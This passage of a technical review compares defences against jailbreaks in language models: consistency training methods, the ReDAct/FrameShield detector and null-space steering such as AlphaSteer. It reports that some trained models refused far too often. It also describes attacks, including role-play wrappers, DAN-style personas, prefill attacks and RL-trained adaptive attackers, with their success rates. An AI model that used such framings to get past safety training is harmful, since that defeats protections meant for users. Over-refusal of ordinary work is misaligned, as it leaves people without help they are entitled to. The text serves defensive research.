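The two methods also led to different kinds of refusal. In one jailbreak, Gemini was told to play a cocky expert who never declines a question, and then asked how to extract a precursor of the drug MDMA. After BCT, the model dropped the role and refused, whereas after ACT it stayed in character, warned about the danger and gave no instructions. ACT had evidently not removed the role-play from the model's processing, which makes sense because the loss excludes the wrapper's tokens and the model can still attend to them as it writes.

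### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more targets. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the values inside each layer's MLP, and attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much each token attends to every other token. Both compare the tokens that the plain and wrapped prompts share, using the original model's values for the plain prompt. The researchers trained five models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them.

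The jailbreak experiments started with 400 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each with four wrapped versions. A filter like the one in the ACT study left between 65 and 175 requests per model. The evaluation tested each model on 100 prompts from each of ClearHarm, JailbreakBench and a held-out part of WildJailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three sets.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
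|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 44% | 41% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 23% | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 6% | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 26% | 29% | 24% |

AttCT roughly halved attack success on the Gemma models, had little effect on Llama and Qwen3-8B, and made Qwen3-4B much less safe. Qwen3-4B had refused nearly everything before training, which left little room for improvement and only 65 requests for its training data.

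BCT's near-total failure here conflicts with the earlier study, in which it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on the same two Gemma 3 models from 88.8% to 33.7% and from 76.4% to 11.0%. The amount of training may explain the difference. Gautam and colleagues used far fewer requests and trained only a small LoRA adapter, while Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly and searched for a good learning rate for each method.

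The paper's jailbreak results for ACT are unusable. One table gives ACT the same average success rates as BCT on all three test sets, but according to another table's caption, the researchers did not test ACT on jailbreaks. The claim that AttCT performs within the margin of error of ACT therefore has no clear support.

Gautam and colleagues also report that training preserved general ability, as measured by tests of arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. Scores for the Llama and Qwen models changed by about one percentage point at most. All 16 trained versions of the two Gemma models matched the untrained score to three decimal places. An exact match across all of them is so unlikely that the evaluation may have run the original models by mistake. The paper gives no over-refusal results for the jailbreak-trained models.

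Matching activations on the prompt does little against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial", and the model continues from there. These words come after the prompt, so they cannot affect its activations. The ACT loss is zero from the start and provides no training signal. In a further experiment, prefills raised compliance by 52 percentage points in untrained Llama-3.1-8B and by 50 points after ACT, but had no effect after BCT.

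### Whether attention to the wrapper causes compliance

AttCT came from a hypothesis that Gautam and colleagues call wrapper leakage. Under this hypothesis, the request's tokens attend too much to the wrapper, and the information they pick up makes the model comply. If so, the model should comply more often when these tokens attend more to the wrapper.

The test used 200 harmful requests from AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The wrappers included DAN-style personas and an academic role-play, with polite but harmless wording as a control. The analysis kept only the requests that each model refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen, 130 for Llama and only 32 for Mistral. Jailbreak wrappers drew attention away from the request, but they did so equally whether the model complied or refused, so the hypothesis did not hold in the form tested.

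This result shows that the amount of attention to the wrapper doesn't predict which jailbreaks succeed, but that attention may still matter. If the model couldn't attend to the wrapper, it would process only the plain request, and it had refused all of these requests when they were plain. Attention to the wrapper could therefore be necessary for compliance without being enough to cause it. Averages over many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) could also hide a few heads that matter.

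Next, the researchers had a model answer the same wrapped prompt 100 times, with random variation in the wording of its answers. Activations from the first few words of the answer predicted well whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B would comply. This adds little to the test of the hypothesis because the prompt was identical each time, so attention within it could not have differed between answers that complied and answers that refused.

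In their last experiment, setting the output of selected attention heads to zero substantially reduced compliance with jailbreaks and left answers to benign prompts largely unchanged. Weakening the heads instead, or changing where they attended, had small and inconsistent effects. The most effective way to choose heads was by the size of their output, rather than by how much they attended to the wrapper. Particular heads therefore help cause compliance, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so by passing on information from the wrapper.

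### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT trains on a fixed set of refusals, which the model may memorise. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model being trained write its own answer y to the wrapped prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain prompt, then scores each token of that answer:

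δᵢ = log P_trained(yᵢ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_original(yᵢ | plain prompt, earlier tokens)

Training lowers δ on average. If the trained model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the original model gives it 0.01, δ is log(0.8/0.01) = log 80, or about 4.4, and the update makes "Sure" less likely. This method is called on-policy consistency training (OPCT), where "on-policy" means that the current version of the model generates the training text.

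Han and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench requests, each with a PAIR version, and tested on 100 others. Ordinary PAIR attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of test requests before training and on at most about 4% after training with either BCT or OPCT.

They also ran an adaptive attack, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 held-out requests. Attackers succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests against the undefended models. Against BCT, they succeeded on 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b. Against OPCT, the rates for the same models were 0%, 1.2% and 0%. These figures come from the detailed results, and the main text gives lower ones for BCT.

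The next table gives scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Model | Training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
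| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

BCT stopped every adaptive attack on gpt-oss-20b, but this means little because the training severely damaged the model's abilities. Han and colleagues note that the trained model refused far too often. OPCT preserved much more ability, but the losses were still too large to call "minimal". Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on IFEval.

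BCT doesn't always do this much damage, judging by the much smaller MMLU changes in the earlier study. Irpan and colleagues trained once on at least 830 examples, whereas Han and colleagues trained five to nine times on 100 refusals, with no harmless requests and at ten times the learning rate they used for OPCT. The advantage Han and colleagues found for OPCT may therefore depend partly on how they set up BCT. They did not train ACT on these pairs or measure how often the jailbreak-trained models refused wrapped benign prompts.

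### Retraining compared with editing at run time

None of these studies compares retraining with a run-time edit on the same model, but the reported figures suggest that computing time is rarely the deciding factor. Han and colleagues trained all three models with BCT in a total of about 20 minutes, compared with roughly 16 hours for OPCT, which generates new answers at every step. ACT needs access to activations during training, so Irpan and colleagues consider BCT easier to use in production. Models trained with any of the three methods run at their original speed. SafeInt also trains in minutes, and neither it nor JBShield noticeably slows the model.

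The larger difference between retraining and a run-time edit is their effect on ordinary prompts. Retraining changes the weights that process every prompt, so a mistake can make the model worse at mathematics or following instructions, as happened with Qwen3-8B. A developer would have to test the whole model again and repeat the training for each new version. A run-time edit doesn't change the weights, and the operator can switch it off or, as in JBShield, apply it only to flagged prompts. But it requires a serving system that can change activations while the model runs, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the edit out, whereas a retrained model has the defence in its weights.

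## How ReDAct separates the goal of a prompt from its framing

Activation consistency training compares a wrapped prompt with its plain version, so both prompts in a pair contain the same request. ReDAct (Representation Disentanglement on Activations) also uses pairs in which the wrapper stays the same and the request changes. Farzam and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*, train it to turn a frozen model's activations into two vectors, one for the prompt's goal (what the user wants) and one for its framing (how the prompt presents that goal, which in a jailbreak means the wrapper). Their jailbreak detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector.

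### Two kinds of pairs

The training prompts come from GoalFrameBench. The ReDAct researchers started with wrapped harmful prompts from the work that introduced PAIR and benign prompts mainly from JailbreakBench, then had GPT-4.1 write two kinds of variations.

In one kind, the prompts share a goal but frame it differently. For example, one prompt asks about cheating in online exams for a film script, and another asks about it as research for a cyberpunk story. In the other kind, the framing stays the same and the goal changes. For example, a desperate friend asks a trusted adviser for help with bribing a university official in one prompt and with malware in another. The harmless film script about preventing piracy, described in the first section, also comes from this collection.

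This produced 5,286 prompts. The researchers then added the goals as bare requests, which they treat as having a "null framing", bringing the total to 6,269 prompts. Two prompts with the same goal but different framings form a goal pair, and two with the same framing but different goals form a framing pair. There are 86,824 goal pairs and 89,419 framing pairs.

The framings in this collection are looser than fixed templates, and part of the story can change with the goal. In the malware version of the adviser prompt, for example, the friend has a struggling business instead of a child applying to university. GPT-4.1 was also told to avoid stating the goal openly when it wrote a new framing, but to make the goal explicit and central when it wrote a new goal. How openly a prompt states its goal therefore depends partly on which of these tasks produced it, and a network could pick up on this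 difference.

### The training losses

ReDAct takes an activation h from one layer and passes it through two small networks, or heads. One produces the goal vector v_g and the other the framing vector v_f. A third network, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from the two vectors. The main training objective is

L = L_contrastive + λ_orth · L_orth + λ_recon · L_recon

where the two λs set the weight of their terms.

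The contrastive loss is the same kind that SafeInt uses, but it compares individual goals instead of harmful and harmless groups. Before training, the goal vector for a film scene about robbing a bank might be closer to the vector for a film scene about piracy than to the vector for a plain question about robbing a bank. Training the goal head reverses this. The framing head has a corresponding loss that pulls the two film scenes together and pushes the plain question away.

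The orthogonality loss discourages the heads from producing the same vector:

L_orth = mean of (v_g·v_f)²

If v_g = (1, 0) and v_f = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. The penalty is zero when the vectors are at right angles, but such vectors can still contain the same information. For example, if the heads output (x, 0) and (0, x), the dot product is always zero, but each vector can be computed from the other.

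Gradient reversal deals with this problem more directly. In its usual form, it trains a small extra network to predict the framing from the goal vector, and trains the goal head to make that prediction worse. The same can be done for goal information in the framing vector.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared error of the decoder:

L_recon = mean of ‖decoder(v_g, v_f) − h‖²

The reconstruction loss keeps the heads from discarding information that doesn't help reduce the other losses. As a side effect, anything in the activation that is neither goal nor framing, such as the prompt's length, also has to go into one of the two vectors.

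None of these terms depends on whether a goal is harmful. Training requires only information about which prompts share a goal or a framing. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training takes a few hours on one H100 graphics processor.

The researchers also prove that, with unlimited data and as the contrastive loss's constant τ approaches zero, the best solution has a goal vector that fully identifies the goal and a framing vector that fully identifies the framing. The proof does not show that either vector excludes the other's information, so a goal vector that also identified the framing would still satisfy it.

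### Why some overlap remains

Farzam and colleagues choose λ_orth to allow some "controlled leakage" between the vectors rather than separate them completely. If the weight is too small, both heads may learn the same mixture of goal and framing. If it is too large, reconstruction may get worse, or the vectors may lose information that a detector could use about how goal and framing interact.

They also argue that some overlap is unavoidable because not every goal fits every framing. A chemistry lesson is a natural setting for a question about making a drug, but an odd one for a question about bribing a university official. The two vectors have to reflect such constraints for the decoder to rebuild realistic activations.

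The practical argument is reasonable. The second argument shows that the goal and framing vectors will be statistically related, but it doesn't prove the researchers' conclusion that the vectors' dot product must stay above zero. For example, one head could use the first half of the coordinates and the other head the second half. The dot product would then always be zero, even if certain goals nearly always came with certain framings.

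### How far the separation succeeded

To measure the separation, the researchers used η², the share of a vector's variation that the differences between groups account for:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Suppose one coordinate has the values 1 and 3 for two prompts with one goal, and 5 and 7 for two prompts with another. The squared distances from the overall mean of 4 add up to 20. Replacing each value with its group's mean, 2 or 6, reduces that sum to 16, so η² is 16/20, or 0.8. The table shows how much of the variation in each vector the prompts' goals and framings explain.

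| Model | Goal vector, by goal | Goal vector, by framing | Framing vector, by goal | Framing vector, by framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
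| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The goal vector separates goal from framing better than the framing vector does. In Llama-3-8B, goals explain about twice as much of the goal vector as framings do (0.37 compared with 0.18). The framing vector, which FrameShield uses, is much more mixed, with framings explaining 0.22 of it and goals 0.18.

The Mistral-7B row is doubtful because the paper's main results instead give 0.37 and 0.12 for the goal vector and 0.19 and 0.23 for the framing vector. Those values would make Mistral similar to most of the other models. If the table is right, Mistral's framing vector reflects the goal slightly more than the framing, which contradicts the researchers' statement that each vector always matches its own factor best.

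These values are also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Even for random vectors, η² averages

(number of groups − 1) / (number of prompts − 1)

GoalFrameBench has 983 bare requests, so it may have as many as 983 goals. If the measurement covered all 6,269 prompts, chance would give about 0.16 for goals. Most of the apparent goal information in the framing vector could then be due to chance, and the separation would be better than it looks. The 0.22 for framing also needs to be compared with a chance level, which depends on the number of framings. Shuffling the labels and measuring again would estimate both chance levels. The researchers do report that training reduced leakage compared with randomly initialised heads.

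### Looking for unusual framings

FrameShield assumes that benign prompts present their goals differently from jailbreaks. It learns what benign framing vectors look like and flags prompts that don't fit:

1. Take about 1,200 benign prompts from GoalFrameBench and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their framing vectors.
2. Rotate the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and afterwards every coordinate has a variance of one.
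3. Discard the coordinates that had the most variance before whitening, enough of them to account for 80% of the total.
4. For a new prompt, add up the squares of the remaining whitened coordinates. This sum is the residual score.
5. Flag the prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile for benign prompts.

Suppose the framing vectors have three coordinates after rotation, with variances of 8, 1 and 1. The first accounts for 80% of the total variance, so FrameShield discards it. A prompt that differs from the mean by (4, 1, 2) then scores 1² + 2² = 5. If benign vectors follow a normal distribution, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, whose 95th percentile for two coordinates is 5.99. FrameShield would let this prompt through, but flag one that differs by (0, 2, 2) and scores 8. The second prompt is closer to the mean overall, but differs more in the coordinates where benign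 prompts vary little. Derya and Sunar's outlier detector, RTV, uses the Mahalanobis distance and so keeps all the coordinates.

The intended false alarm rate is 5%, which would mean a large number of wrongly flagged prompts in a busy service.

FrameShield has two versions. FrameShield-Last uses the model's final layer. FrameShield-Crit uses the layer in the second half of the network where the scores of harmful and benign prompts differ most, relative to their spread. FrameShield-Crit therefore needs labelled harmful prompts, even though ReDAct's losses do not.

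### Results against JBShield

The main comparison with JBShield used prompts from GoalFrameBench. Each cell gives accuracy, then the F1 score.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
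| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

FrameShield-Crit is more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, though only by 0.01 on Llama-3-8B. Its F1 score is lower than JBShield's on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. FrameShield-Last is more accurate than JBShield on every model except Llama-2-7B, where it is far behind. Choosing a layer lowered accuracy on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which the researchers attribute to difficulty training ReDAct at some layers.

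The researchers give no false alarm rates for these tests, but accuracy and F1 together allow an estimate. F1 depends on the share of all test prompts that the detector correctly flags (TP) and the share it gets wrong:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + errors)

On Llama-2-7B, FrameShield-Last misclassified 42% of the prompts and had an F1 score of 0.70. These figures imply that about 49% of the prompts were harmful ones it correctly flagged, and only about 9% were harmless ones it correctly let through. If all the models had the same test set, their scores together are consistent with about half of its prompts being harmful. FrameShield-Last would then have wrongly flagged roughly 80% of harmless prompts on Llama-2-7B and about 65% on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-0.5B, but only about 4% on Llama-3-8B.

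By the same estimate, FrameShield-Crit had fewer false alarms; its highest rate was about 25%, on Vicuna-13B. However, it caught only about half the harmful prompts on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-0.5B. JBShield wrongly flagged about 25% to 50% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. A threshold at the 95th percentile doesn't ensure a 5% false alarm rate, possibly because the benign framing vectors don't follow a normal distribution or the harmless test prompts differed from the reference set.

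A second comparison, on the original PAIR prompts, also included Llama Guard and GradSafe, a gradient-based detector. FrameShield-Last had the highest accuracy on most models, for example 0.97 on Vicuna-7B, compared with 0.91 for JBShield and 0.75 for Llama Guard. But the detectors do not seem to have been tested on the same mix of prompts. The scores for Llama Guard and GradSafe are consistent with a test on harmful prompts only. On such a test, FrameShield-Last's accuracy of 0.97 would imply an F1 score of 0.98, but its F1 score was 0.86, so its test must have included harmless prompts. JBShield had a higher F1 score than FrameShield-Last on six of the eight models, and on Qwen3-4B it was also more accurate than either version of FrameShield.

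### Harmless goals in jailbreak framings

FrameShield never uses the goal vector, although ReDAct learned to recover the goal and did so better than it recovered the framing. This is hard to square with the researchers' own account of why jailbreaks work. They model a language model's willingness to comply as a weighted sum:

willingness = w(framing) · (benefits of the task − penalties for violating policy)

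The model complies if the weighted sum of a request's scores is above a threshold, and the framing sets the weights. Suppose there are two considerations, helpfulness and harm. A harmful request scores (2, −5), and a harmless one scores (2, 0). With both weights at 1, as in a plain prompt, the totals are −3 and 2. If a film script lowers the weight on harm to 0.2, the totals become 1 and 2. With a threshold of zero, the film script changes the decision only for the harmful request, from refusal to compliance. Under this account, the framing alone can't show whether a prompt is dangerous.

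GoalFrameBench contains the prompts needed to test this. Its film scripts about cheating in exams and about preventing piracy have almost the same framing. How FrameShield should treat the piracy script depends on what "benign" means in the reference set and the test.

If "benign" means that a prompt has a harmless goal, the piracy script is benign and its framing counts as normal. A framing vector with no information about goals would be nearly the same for the piracy and exam scripts, so FrameShield would let the exam script through. FrameShield could tell the two apart only if information about goals had leaked into the framing vector. If "benign" instead means that a prompt has an ordinary framing, the piracy script counts as a jailbreak, and blocking it improves the measured accuracy.

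Farzam and colleagues refer to both benign prompts and benign framings without making clear which definition of "benign" their test uses, and they report no separate score for harmless goals in jailbreak framings. JBShield's high false alarm rate is some evidence that the harmless test prompts included ones with jailbreak framings, because it had been much more accurate on plain instructions. Under either definition, the overall accuracy doesn't show that FrameShield avoids flagging harmless goals in jailbreak framings.

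A further test suggests that the detector depends on the goal in some models. The researchers calibrated FrameShield on some categories of goal, such as fraud, and tested it on others. A detector that used only the framing should do about equally well on both. FrameShield-Crit's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.89 to 0.75 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B. It rose by 0.06 or 0.07 on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-0.5B. The researchers describe the gap as relatively small in most cases, but the largest drop was on Qwen2.5-7B, which had the best result in the main test.

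### What a detector using the goal vector would need

The goal vector groups prompts by what they ask for, but it doesn't show which groups are harmful. A detector would also need a classifier trained on goal vectors labelled as harmful or harmless. This classifier could be trained only on the bare requests in GoalFrameBench, then tested on the same kinds of goal inside wrappers. If ReDAct has recovered the goal, accuracy should hardly fall.

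The ordinary classifiers in *Before the Last Token* (2026) are probes that read a prompt's last token. They catch most plain harmful requests from SorryBench but miss a substantial share of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these, but it would also flag more of the harmless XSTest questions.

The labels would have to depend on the hidden request instead of the wrapper. Wu and Wei (2026) built a dataset with such labels in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They had Claude rewrite each harmful request and produce a harmless twin with as many of the same words as possible. For instance, a request for a printer that produces passable twenty pound notes became a request for one that produces passable stage money. They then placed both twins in the same wrapper, one of 261 wrappers in total. A detector that responds only to the wrapper would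 give both twins the same score, so it would do no better than guessing, however well it detects jailbreaks. FrameShield could do better only by relying on leaked goal information.

Wu and Wei also estimated how many labelled examples a probe needs to judge whether statements are true. A probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while one on a 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. The numbers for jailbreaks may differ, but a goal classifier for a large model might not need a very large dataset.

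Someone would also have to check GoalFrameBench's labels, because it relies on GPT-4.1 to change the goal or the framing while preserving the other, and this could introduce errors. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise puts harmful requests and harmless counterparts in the same wrappers. Nobody had independently validated the counterparts, and its researchers found that one was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing the two changed the results they rechecked by at most 0.81 percentage points.

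Even with good labels, wrappers can make harmful goals harder to recognise. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each with and without a wrapper, to test a classifier that reads Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns. Its area under the ROC curve for telling harmful goals from harmless ones fell from 0.936 on plain prompts to 0.803 on wrapped ones. Wrapping mainly lowered the scores of the harmful goals. Among the wrapped harmful prompts, the 27 that succeeded also tended to score lower than the 73 that failed, so a detector based on these scores would miss successful jailbreaks more often than failed ones.

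ReDAct's goal pairs might reduce this problem, because training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that wrap the same request differently. The framing vector could also help. Zhang and colleagues' JBShield flags a prompt only if it finds both harmful content and a jailbreak signal, and a detector built on ReDAct could apply the same rule to its goal and framing vectors. It might have to read them at different layers, since the goal and framing signals peak at different depths in Llama-2-7B.

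## How InDe-LLM and null-space methods project out benign context

FrameShield discards the coordinates in which benign framings vary most and looks for anything unusual in the rest. A similar method could help recover a hidden request when a wrapper makes a harmful prompt resemble ordinary text. The defence would discard the part of the activation that ordinary text accounts for and look for the harmful intention in what remains.

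### Separating the intention from its context

Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented *InDe-LLM*, a defence of this kind, at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. They start from a weakness of ordinary steering defences, which miss harmful prompts when a seemingly benign context shifts them toward benign ones along the steering vector these defences rely on. Ball and colleagues measured a similar shift in successful jailbreaks.

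InDe-LLM has three steps:

1. Project the input's embedding into a "benign-invariant subspace", to separate the harmful intention from its context.
2. Use the model's own concept of harmfulness to recognise that intention.
3. Steer the activations toward refusal.

The paper's abstract gives no equations, and "benign-invariant" could mean at least two things. Benign inputs might have almost no component in the subspace, so that any sizeable component is suspicious. Or they might all have nearly the same component, so that only departures from that shared value are suspicious.

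According to the abstract, InDe-LLM outperforms other defences by 27.2% to 43.5% across three models and ten attacks, keeps high utility on benign inputs and transfers well to unseen attacks. The abstract doesn't name the models or attacks, or specify what the percentages measure. If a rival defence blocked 60% of attacks, a gain of 27.2 percentage points would raise this to 87.2%, but a relative gain of 27.2% would raise it to only 76.3%. The range could also reflect differences between models, attacks or rival defences. The abstract doesn't specify whether the benign inputs included harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which would be the hardest test of the claim that the method separates intention from context.

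The papers on two other defences, AlphaSteer and NullSteer, give equations for a closely related idea. InDe-LLM's construction may differ, but these equations show what projecting out benign context can and can't do.

### An edit that vanishes on benign activations

Ordinary refusal steering adds the same vector to every activation. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the added vector depend on the activation h:

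h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a square matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers, so Δ is 4,096 × 4,096. Ideally, Δh would be zero for every benign prompt and equal to a refusal vector r for every harmful one.

The method deals with the benign prompts first. Let H be a matrix whose columns are the activations of N benign prompts. The edit leaves all of them unchanged if ΔH = 0. To guarantee this, write Δ as a product of two matrices,

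Δ = Δ̃P

and choose P so that PH = 0. Then ΔH = Δ̃PH = 0, whatever Δ̃ is. This leaves Δ̃ free to handle the harmful prompts.

To build P, one needs the directions that no benign activation uses. A direction u qualifies if u·h = 0 for every column h of H, and the set of all such directions is called the null space. (Strictly, it is the left null space of H.) If the columns of Û are orthonormal directions that span this space, then

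P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P keeps only the part that lies in the null space. This projects out every direction that benign activations use, not just one.

The eigenvectors of the matrix HHᵀ supply the directions. For any vector u of length one,

uᵀHHᵀu = (u·h₁)² + (u·h₂)² + … + (u·h_N)²

If u is an eigenvector, this sum is its eigenvalue. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are exactly those orthogonal to every benign activation. The size of HHᵀ also doesn't depend on the number of prompts, which keeps the calculation manageable for a large benign set.

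The harmful prompts then determine Δ̃. Let M contain their activations as columns, and let every column of R be the refusal vector r. AlphaSteer minimises

‖Δ̃PM − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term makes the edit resemble r on harmful prompts, and the second discourages large edits. This is ordinary regularised linear regression, which has an exact solution:

Δ̃ = R(PM)ᵀ [PM(PM)ᵀ + αPPᵀ]⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for every matrix. The formula gives the answer directly, so the method needs no gradient-based training.

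P restricts only which part of an activation the edit depends on. The vector the edit adds can point in any direction, including directions present in benign activations.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose activations have three numbers and the benign set contains (4, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). These two span the first two axes, and neither has a third component. HHᵀ is then

| | | |
|---|---|---|
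| 17 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third axis has an eigenvalue of zero, and the other two have positive eigenvalues. P therefore sets the first two numbers of any activation to zero and keeps the third.

A harmful request inside a film script might have the activation (5, 2, 3), which the projection turns into (0, 0, 3). Ideally, the 5 and the 2 come from the ordinary features of a film script, and the 3 comes from the harmful intention.

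Let the refusal vector be r = (−2, 4, 0). If this prompt is the only harmful example and α is zero, the solution is

Δh = (h₃/3) · r

where h₃ is the third number in h. With λ = 1, the harmful prompt moves from (5, 2, 3) to (3, 6, 3), while (4, 1, 0) stays where it is. With α = 1, the harmful prompt would get only 0.9 times r.

The model continues from (3, 6, 3), which still contains the wrapper's influence, and never processes the projected vector (0, 0, 3) on its own. So AlphaSteer uses the separated component to set how strongly it steers the activation toward refusal, but it does not restore the activation of the plain request.

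The defence can fail on harmless prompts. Suppose someone asks an innocent question in a format that the benign set lacks, and the question's activation is (4, 1, 3). The projection gives (0, 0, 3), the same as for the harmful film script, so the defence pushes the model toward refusal at full strength. A detector that read only the projected vector couldn't tell the two prompts apart either.

A null-space method can also miss harmful requests. If the wrapper or the wording gives a harmful request the activation (5, 2, 0), its projection is (0, 0, 0), and the edit does nothing at any strength. The request may still be recognisable, because there may be no benign prompt with that combination of 5 and 2. But the benign span contains every linear combination of the benign activations, including extreme ones such as (500, −200, 0). RTV, the outlier detector that Derya and Sunar built, would flag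 that activation because it is so far from the reference prompts, whereas a null-space method would leave it unchanged.

Fixing the first failure can make the second worse. If the developer adds the unusual benign prompt (4, 1, 3) to H, the benign activations span all three dimensions. P is then zero, and the defence never edits anything. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves many more directions outside the benign span, but each new kind of benign prompt still reduces the number of directions the defence can respond to.

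### Choosing a null space from real activations

In real data, the exact null space usually contains only the zero vector. AlphaSteer uses about 14,000 benign prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline to answer. This is more than three times the number of dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and small differences between the prompts give every direction at least a slight benign component.

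Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space, so PH is only approximately zero. They set the share of directions to 0.6. If this is a fraction of all directions, about 2,460 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B are available to the edit.

The size of the remaining effect depends on the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue divided by N is the average squared component of the benign activations in that direction. If this average is 0.04 for the third axis in the three-number example, a typical benign prompt has a third component of about 0.2 and gets 0.2/3, or about 7%, of the refusal vector. Raising λ to make the defence work on harmful prompts also enlarges this error on benign ones, and at λ = 5 the same benign prompt gets a third of the refusal vector.

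An average can also hide rare prompts. Suppose one benign prompt in 1,000 has a third component of 3 and the others have none. The average square is 9/1,000, or 0.009, which is smaller than in the previous case. The method would count the third axis as part of the null space and steer that one prompt toward refusal at full strength, even though it was in the benign set. Someone who regularly writes such prompts would regularly have them steered toward refusal, even though the average effect is small.

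HHᵀ uses the activations without subtracting their mean, which also affects the directions the method selects. Suppose every benign activation had a third component of exactly 10. The variance along the third axis would be zero, so a method that looked for low-variance directions would select that axis and then edit every benign prompt. A method based on HHᵀ correctly excludes the axis because the average squared component is 100. InDe-LLM would also exclude it if "benign-invariant" means that benign inputs have no component along a direction, but if the term means that they all have the same component, InDe-LLM could keep the axis and check for departures from 10.

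### What wrapped benign prompts would add

AlphaSteer's listed benign sources don't include harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. To see what difference they would make, suppose again that a wrapper adds the same vector w to any request. Let b be a plain harmless request and b + g a plain harmful one, where g is the harmful content. Since Δb = 0, the edits for the two wrapped versions are

Δ(b + w) = Δw

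Δ(b + g + w) = Δg + Δw

If w lies partly outside the benign span, Δw can be nonzero. When the harmful examples include wrapped prompts, the regression may learn to respond mainly to w, because the wrapper is an easy way to identify harmful examples. Δ would then push a harmless role-play toward refusal about as strongly as a harmful one.

Under these idealised conditions, the method does project out the wrapper if H includes wrapped benign prompts. If b and b + w are both in the benign span, so is their difference, w. The constraint then makes Δw zero, so the wrapped harmful request gets the same edit, Δg, as the plain one.

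SafeInt could not achieve this under the same assumption because its training objective also required plain harmful requests to stay unchanged. A null-space method doesn't need that condition, since pushing a plain harmful request toward refusal causes no problems.

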